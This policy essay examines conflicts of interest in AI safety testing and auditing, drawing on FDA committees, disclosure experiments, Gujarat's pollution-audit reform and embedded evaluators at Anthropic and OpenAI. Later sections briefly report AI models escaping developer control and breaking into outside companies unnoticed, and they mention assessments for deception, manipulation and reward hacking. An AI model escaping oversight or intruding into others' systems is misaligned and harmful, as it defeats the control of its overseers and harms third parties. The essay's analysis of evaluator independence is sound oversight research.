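Under these rules, only members appointed as individuals have to be independent, which weakens the Commission's argument that applying the rules to JTC 21 would shut out AI providers. Microsoft could join an expert group as a company, and the group would then have to publish Microsoft's name and the minutes.

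The rules don't cap industry's share of the seats, and they call for balance only "as far as possible". Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that big business could still dominate. The European Ombudsman judged the new system more robust and transparent than the old one, and both assessments may be right.

Members of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees may not take part in a meeting that could affect their own financial interests or those of their family or employer. The agency can waive this ban if it needs a member's expertise enough. FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) explains that the agency must then publish its reasons for the waiver and the type, nature and size of the interest, such as $10,001 to $25,000 of shares in a competing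 firm, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. A waiver can also let the person speak without voting. Under an FDA notice (2008), anyone whose family held disqualifying interests worth more than $50,000 generally couldn't take part, however much the committee needed them.

A 1997 law requires each FDA drug advisory panel to have a seat for drug companies, which carries no vote. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop other industry employees from serving as official members where the law allowed, except in rare cases where nobody else had the expertise. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* expected little change, since most industry members already held the non-voting seats.

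The FDA's system has gaps. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, objected that the agency doesn't publish ties that create only the appearance of a conflict. Members of the public who speak at meetings don't have to disclose anything, yet speakers reported a conflict in 43% of 1,481 testimonies, according to PharmaVoice. Patient and consumer representatives may also work with groups funded by drug companies, and *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) says the FDA has paid less attention to those ties. A charity on an AI committee could have the same problem if a developer funds its work.

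More than 5,400 medical journals use a standard form that asks authors who supported the work and which companies have paid them in the past 36 months. Disclosures often leave out what the funder did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a review of 192 statin trials, found that only 20 of the 95 papers declaring industry funding described the sponsor's role.

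### What AI test writers require now

| Body | Who takes part | Interests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert groups | Published | Individuals declare theirs; other members' are public | Members, but not observers |
| FDA committees | Published | Reported to the FDA; published if waived | Members without a conflict or with a waiver |
| JTC 21 | No published list | Consultants needn't name their clients publicly | National delegations |
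| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations published, but not their task groups | Organisations name their staff to NIST | NIST, for its own drafts |
| AILuminate | Authors and employers listed in its paper | Employers only | An open working group, by consensus |

None of the safeguards that MLCommons cites for AILuminate requires engineers from tested companies to recuse themselves. Recusal is also awkward in a group that decides by consensus, because there may be no formal vote to abstain from and an engineer would have to leave the discussion.

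Public money could widen the choice of people who remain after recusals. The Commission can refund expert-group members' travel and, in exceptional cases, pay independent individuals up to €450 a day. A charity's representative gets no fee under these rules, though the EU does give grants to the consumer and trade union organisations that work on standards. At €450 a day, a delegate who worked one day a week for 45 weeks would cost €20,250 a year, and five delegates about €101,000. That is little compared with the cost of building and running a safety test, and it would let charities send people to more than the occasional meeting.

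### What happens when advisers disclose

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosure. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The researchers asked 147 students to play one of two roles. "Estimators" guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jars closely and suggested a value for each.

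Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed a jar's value accurately. The others earned more when the guess was too high, and half of their advice came with a note saying so. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
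| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50, so estimators made larger errors with disclosure than without it. The increases in the advice and in the errors were statistically significant, while the fall in estimators' earnings was just short of significance.

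The jars were a flawed test because students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. After disclosure the average guess was almost exactly right, but the errors were larger because individual guesses were more scattered.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 when the conflict was not disclosed and $255,000 when it was. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

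Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why disclosing a conflict may make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In a follow-up, people judged misleading advice less unethical if the conflict had been disclosed first. A smaller group of advisers instead toned down their advice so that it would seem credible.

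Disclosure's effect on advisers has held up better than its effect on listeners. A direct replication of the house experiment again found more inflated advice after disclosure, but little or no evidence that listeners' estimates got worse. In the pooled results of the two experiments, listeners did lose money. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports experiments in which disclosure reduced bias where people thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after oneself. An engineer who believes she is in a working group to protect users may therefore react differently to disclosure from one whose employer sent her to protect a product.

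Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two prize draws, and some gained only if the person they advised picked the worse one. Of the people who received bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% when the adviser had disclosed it. They trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable about seeming to accuse the adviser of corruption. The effect was smaller when someone else revealed the conflict privately, when people chose out of the adviser's sight, or when they had time to think.

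A working group could copy those conditions fairly easily. Staff could circulate a list of members' interests before the meeting, and members could vote in writing a few days after it. Loewenstein and colleagues also found that people gave conflicted advice less weight if they heard clearly unbiased advice at the same time. This is a reason to have an independent specialist propose a pass mark alongside the developers' own.

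The participants were mostly students playing for a few dollars, whereas committee members can question each other and will meet again. But members still couldn't learn from a disclosure how large the developer's bias is (b in the earlier model), only that it probably isn't zero.

### Whether professionals correct for a disclosed interest

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested disclosure on expert reviewers rather than students, and found no significant effect on their scores. The trial covered 1,480 real manuscripts and 838 reviewers at a leading emergency medicine journal, and a computer assigned reviewers to see the authors' disclosures or not. On a scale from 1 to 5, papers averaged 2.74 from reviewers who saw the disclosures and 2.70 from those who didn't. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages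 were 2.96 and 2.85, which was not a significant difference either. The reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them.

The trial can't show whether having to fill in the form makes authors more careful, because every author had to do it. Making authors more careful may be the main benefit of disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues note that, in fields such as product safety, disclosure rules have tended to work by changing the behaviour of those who must disclose. The evidence from medicine is mixed, though. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a paper on the perverse effects of disclosure, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug; the federal law that followed had little effect on average payments to doctors and led to larger payments going to fewer of them.

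### What sponsored drug studies show about cause

The largest body of evidence on whether funding is linked to favourable results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

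The usual checks on quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random allocation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment).

Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is stronger than the comparison allows because nobody assigned sponsors to products at random. A company may pay for trials of drugs that it already expects to work, compare its drugs with weak rivals, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. The first would make sponsored results look better without any bias in the studies, while the other two would mislead doctors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those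 with mixed funding, which leaves the same doubt about the cause.

Whatever the cause, the review is a reason not to rely on quality checklists. A benchmark could likewise pass every such check and still favour its sponsors through the hazards it covers. A drug trial usually tests one sponsor's product, though, while an AI benchmark often grades models from several competing sponsors, so the bias to look for in a consortium's test is leniency towards all of them.

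### Whether conflicted committee members vote differently

FDA committees publish votes, so researchers can check whether members with financial ties favour the companies that pay them. HealthDay reports on a study of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members recused themselves. The study found only a weak link between conflicts and votes, though each additional person with a conflict was associated with a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

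A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), used the records of 1,379 members and found a bias towards the sponsor only among those with ties to that company alone. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed none. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a link with votes against approval under a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did.

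None of these studies shows what would have happened if the conflicted members had recused themselves. Companies hire people who know a field well, so a member with ties to a company may vote for a drug because she understands it better. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found in *FDA Advisory Committees* (March 2026) that the FDA needed to be more open about how it decides who has a conflict.

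The finding about exclusive ties suggests a rule for only some of an AI committee's decisions. An academic with grants from the makers of both chatbot A and chatbot B has little reason to favour either when the committee debates test questions about self-harm. But both companies want a lenient pass mark, so the two grants wouldn't cancel out when the committee sets one. For that decision, it should treat money from any tested developer as a conflict.

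### What a useful disclosure would contain

Evaluators have begun to write their own guidance. Public bodies from nine countries and the EU cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). In a post for the network, ISED says that evaluators should, at a minimum, disclose any potential conflicts of interest and their relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge whether they need a further independent test. ISED doesn't specify how much detail to give. The EU was still working out its requirements in June 2026, when the EU AI Office asked in its *Call for participants* (2026) for advice on how independent the outside evaluators of the most capable models should be.

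A sentence such as "some members of the working group are employed by AI companies" would arguably satisfy the network's guidance, but it would tell a buyer almost nothing. The disclosure for an imaginary safety test of chatbots A and B might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Money | A's maker and B's maker gave $1 million each; a public fund gave $2 million |
| People | All 30 members, with their employers and any payments from AI companies in the past three years; ten work for tested companies |
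| Access to questions | A's maker read 400 draft prompts in March; the hidden set went to both companies' servers in June |
| Control over publication | Sponsors had 14 days to point out factual errors; none could delay or block the results, or keep its funding secret |
| Scores seen beforehand | The group had seen trial results for A and B before it chose the pass mark |
| Vote on the pass mark | 18 to 9 for a limit of 5%; all ten developer employees voted yes |
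| Recusal | B's engineer left the discussion of how to grade answers about self-harm |
| Dissent | Two charities' reasons for preferring a 2% limit |

The vote is the most informative line in the disclosure. Under the two-thirds rule that ANSI gives as an example, 18 votes out of 27 are exactly enough. Without the ten developer employees, the result would have been 8 in favor and 9 against, so the tested companies decided the pass mark. Readers can see this from the vote without estimating anyone's bias, but they couldn't tell from a list of employers.

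The line on access would have mattered for FrontierMath, because readers didn't know at its launch that OpenAI could see most of the answers.

Some details may have to stay private. The FDA gives ranges instead of exact sums and can leave out a company's name if publishing it would reveal a commercial secret. The EU lets members stay anonymous if naming them could endanger them, which might apply to people who write questions about pathogens. The table could still include the number of anonymous members who work for tested companies.

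### Speaking without a vote

Readers correct poorly for interests they know about, so barring developers from setting the pass mark probably reduces their influence more than disclosing that they helped set it. Developers could have a role modelled on that of the EU's observers and the FDA's industry representatives. They could propose questions, explain how their models fail and comment on drafts, but not vote on the hazards or the pass mark. The other 20 members of the 30-member committee would decide both. ANSI's balance rule is weaker because it limits how many seats developers have but lets them vote.

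Developers would still have influence without a vote. The advisers in the coin experiment had no vote, yet estimators moved towards what they suggested. Recusal can also be incomplete. In the Hydrolevel case, James stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion of the complaint but supplied a paragraph for its reply. Observers in EU expert groups may not help write recommendations. An AI committee would need the same restriction, and its minutes would need to record what each developer asked for.

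Limits on voting also have drawbacks. Developers may put less money and fewer engineers into a test they can't control, and some may leave. In a narrow field such as AI-assisted biology, nearly everyone who understands the question may have worked for a developer. The committee could then use a waiver like the FDA's, letting such a person vote if it published the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days beforehand. Anyone who knew of an equally good specialist without ties could then object before the vote.

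## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even if a committee on which developers have no vote wrote a sound test with a strict pass mark, the result could still depend on the developer. The developer usually chooses who runs the test, pays them, or decides whether to give them access.

### How a fair test gets a friendly evaluator

Suppose the pass mark is a 5% violation rate and chatbot A's true rate is 6%. An honest evaluator who runs 500 prompts has about a 20% chance of measuring 5% or less. If A's maker can see trial results from three honest evaluators running the same test and hire the one with the lowest figure, A's chance of passing rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³).

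When developers choose and pay their evaluators, the effect on safety testing probably gets worse over several years, because developers can give repeat business to evaluators known to be lenient. Strict evaluators can go out of business even if no evaluator ever lowers its standards.

In AI, the developer's control over access to the model may matter more than fees, because several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits.

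Credit ratings are the best-known case of this conflict. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. That agency might have known its biggest clients better, but a finding by Griffin and Tang (2011) makes this explanation less likely in general. Within one agency, the staff who monitored ratings of bundled debts judged them more accurately than the business-minded team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

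In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. Borrowers could no longer wait to see a rating before deciding whether to pay for it, but they could still choose the agency.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to fix the problem. It reports an experiment on factories, conducted with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India.

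Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit from a certified firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included good safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them.

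The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 into a reformed system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to do the work properly. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
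- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because very low readings would have looked suspicious. Under the reform, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the old system understated pollution by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the reform closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

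The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully on plants that hadn't chosen them, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain the result.

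The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the results, since every reformed plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could offer an auditor a side payment. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low couldn't afford to take the samples. The researchers found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence didn't come from the experiment's randomization.

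In a typical year, around 30% of plants submitted no audit. The share was similar in both groups, so the reform didn't get more plants to submit audits. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules.

### What AI testing could copy

A public body could charge every developer a fee, pool the money and assign evaluators at random. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't drop an evaluator who gave them an unfavorable result. This would go further than *Key Institutional Considerations*, which recommends that companies pay for evaluators but not choose them.

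Rechecking results would be easier for chatbots than for factories, because a second evaluator can rerun a sample of the prompts in an afternoon. If an evaluator falsified ten results and the body rechecked 20% at random, it would have about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10). But the auditors and the colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and the same standard procedure. AI graders often disagree, so the body would have to keep the grader, its instructions and the model's settings the same in both runs to draw conclusions from a mismatch.

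The most obvious shortage is of qualified evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more volunteered for the reformed system than it could use. If only four organisations can test whether a chatbot helps people make a pathogen, and two of them have ties to its developer, a lottery can choose only between the other two. The developer might guess who was coming and would have met them before. Public funding to train evaluators might therefore have to come before any lottery.

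Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on what it learned. The reform gave it more accurate reports, and plants cut their pollution because they expected consequences, such as losing their electricity. No comparable body can do this to an AI developer, so an honest report might only embarrass the company. A court order also required plants to submit to audits, whereas AI developers have mostly let evaluators in voluntarily.

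### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in a company's offices with some of the access its own staff have. The evaluators had asked for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because a model can already do harm during training or internal use. Apollo's example is the escape of OpenAI's models that summer, which began well before any final test.

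Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

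Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this better than most. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The operational part is harder to meet, since a team that works in Anthropic's office on Anthropic's computers depends on Anthropic to do its work.

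Anthropic's redactions have already affected what outsiders can check. On 5 November, METR published its review of a section in Anthropic's August risk report. For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

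METR published a longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sincere, but readers know only that evidence is missing and can't judge for themselves whether it supports METR's conclusion.

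Anthropic didn't stop METR from publicly disagreeing with it, and this is the best evidence so far that the arrangement works. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to expectations about future models, so METR's review may or may not have contributed.

OpenAI's version is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic with "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works on site within a scope agreed with OpenAI, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off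 periods. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or controls, including while OpenAI's staff use them internally. Transluce has only six weeks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the task as a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This is useful because an outsider who studies the tests can find flaws that rerunning them would only repeat. But OpenAI had to agree to what each team would examine.

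OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an evaluator lacks that right, readers could take its silence about a danger as reassurance, even when it was never allowed to look for that danger.

The new terms improve on earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

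### Audits by pledge and by law

Both companies link their evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

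The order of those dates is awkward because each company will choose its auditor a month before anyone has to say what the auditor should look for. A company could pick a firm that suits its existing practices and then argue for standards that suit the firm. The accord also gives companies modest commitments to cite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI presented its pilot as keeping its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors.

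Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require audits of large frontier developers, and the yearly independent audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer can't skip the audit if it falls out with its auditor, but it does hire the auditor, much as a plant in Gujarat did before the reform. The law resembles California's SB 53, under which developers publish safety frameworks that they write themselves. If auditors mostly check whether a company followed its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to comply with.

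| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who writes the criteria | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Regulator | Goes to the plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random draw | Central pool | Regulator | Goes to the plant and the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR's donors; Anthropic gives access and workspace | METR for its methods, Anthropic for its thresholds | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions |
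| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Each assessor, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | Presumably depends on each contract |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Presumably the developer | State law and, probably, the developer's own framework | Depends on state rules |

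In all four AI arrangements, the developer selects the evaluator. Random assignment was the first part of the Gujarat reform, and no large AI developer has yet accepted anything like it.

### Do evaluators depend on goodwill?

Some critics think that embedded evaluators do harm by giving a false impression of oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

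METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Kwak's idea that regulators can come to share an industry's outlook applies at least as well to evaluators as to test-writing committees, and giving evaluators desks in a developer's office could strengthen the effect.

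METR's list of published model evaluations gives a sense of how much it depends on developers. It wrote 12 of the 15 reports since 2023 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Developers that keep their weights private have more control over whether METR can study a model properly, particularly before release.

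Evaluators can depend less on developers by raising money elsewhere. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre, though donors may pay it over several years. An evaluator with that much outside funding can keep operating without a developer's approval, but it still needs the developer to give it access to unreleased models.

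In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists don't have to trust their judgement. Scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it much harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She cites METR's investigation of the escape of OpenAI's models, which included a long appendix on its methods but not the prompts it used. She writes that a careful reader's interpretation is "about as good as mine".

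Publishing evidence would expose an evaluator who drew soft conclusions from damning facts, but it helps less with facts the evaluator never saw. In that same investigation, the outsiders couldn't query the model involved, and publishing an appendix couldn't make up for that. The argument is also weaker because the most important evidence at Anthropic is redacted.

Gyges goes too far when he writes that relying on METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Seven weeks after his article, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to do. But he is right about authority. METR largely conceded this point in its June warning, and only the risk to its reputation prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a report it dislikes. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some control over who gets access.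 METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes that no sensitive information leaked.

### Licensed verifiers

Under the leading proposal in American legislatures, the state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organizations, which would compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has written a model bill for a similar scheme.

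The versions differ in what a certificate is worth, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, explains:

- The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed organizations that audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.
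- Connecticut has enacted a pilot lasting several years, in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations. A certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session.

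Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and both writers helped create the model they are promoting. They note that the public knows about OpenAI's escaped models only because the companies involved chose to report the incident. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. A profession of verifiers would build expertise outside the developers and give insurers a basis for pricing the risk. Freedman and Hadfield think much of the talent already exists at METR, Apollo, SecureBio, security companies and the big audit firms.

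The AI Frontiers essay mainly objects that under these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organization that certifies them. Competition is meant to keep verifiers up to date, but they would be competing for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a certificate that is easy to get over one based on current methods. The objection is strongest against SB 813, which would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits and so made a lenient certificate extremely valuable.

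The power to revoke a lax verifier's licence, which supporters can cite as a safeguard, seems to need something like the unannounced visits to back it up. Gujarat's regulator had that power too, and 29% of audits still contained false passes because nobody was rechecking the readings. Connecticut would have at most five verifiers, so the state could also assign them by lot and rerun a sample of their tests without much expense. A licensing scheme could include all of these checks, so the objection is more to how legislators have drafted the schemes than to having verifiers at all.

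### Insurers as referees

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for harm a chatbot causes would have the same reason to hire strict evaluators as the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories and IIHS.

LawAI, which republished the essay, has also published an argument for why insurers may invest in safety when their customers don't. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours, but she gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. Likewise, an insurer that covered several AI developers could pay for a better test of how models answer questions about self-harm and save money on all those developers.

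Insurers now seem to be moving the other way. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mostly blames missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to enforce good practice.

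CSIS mainly describes companies that use AI. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would give insurers more leverage, since they could refuse to cover a developer that denied them access. That might solve the information problem, although insurers would need the same scarce evaluators as everyone else.

A harder problem is that the worst losses could far exceed what a policy pays out. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, and a $5 million test would halve that chance, the test would be worth $50 million a year to the public (0.0005 × $100 billion). An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion would save only $500,000 a year, so it wouldn't insist on the test. A developer could also shop for a lenient insurer, which might collect premiums for many years before a rare disaster showed that it had underestimated the risk. Insurance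 therefore looks more promising for fraud, bad advice and data leaks, where claims come in regularly, than for pathogens.

### Grading the audits

AVERI, the institute that ran one of the double-blind tests of Gemini, observes that a buyer learns very little from the word "audited". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

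Brundage and colleagues regarded level 1 as the best anyone was doing in January 2026. They recommend it as the minimum for all leading developers, and say the companies with the most advanced models should soon reach level 2, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. METR's access at Anthropic is probably a step toward level 2. A level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

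They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between jobs at auditors and developers. Audit findings would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped holding, which would address the problem of a chatbot that changes after its test. A separate nonprofit body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress declined to make companies change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for it.

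The levels describe how closely an auditor looked, and a developer could buy a level 2 audit from a firm it had chosen because it expected the firm to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and say people should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of this group work for organisations that would do the auditing or supply the verifiers, so they also have an interest in how the market develops.

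Cotra's more basic objection also applies to licensed verifiers. She thinks verifying is premature because AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. An auditor in Gujarat could compare a number with a legal limit. An AI auditor could do something similar for answers about self-harm or help with fraud, once a committee had agreed on the grader and the pass mark. For the most serious dangers, Cotra would rather have evaluators gather and publish evidence for now, as scientists do, so that standards can be based on it.
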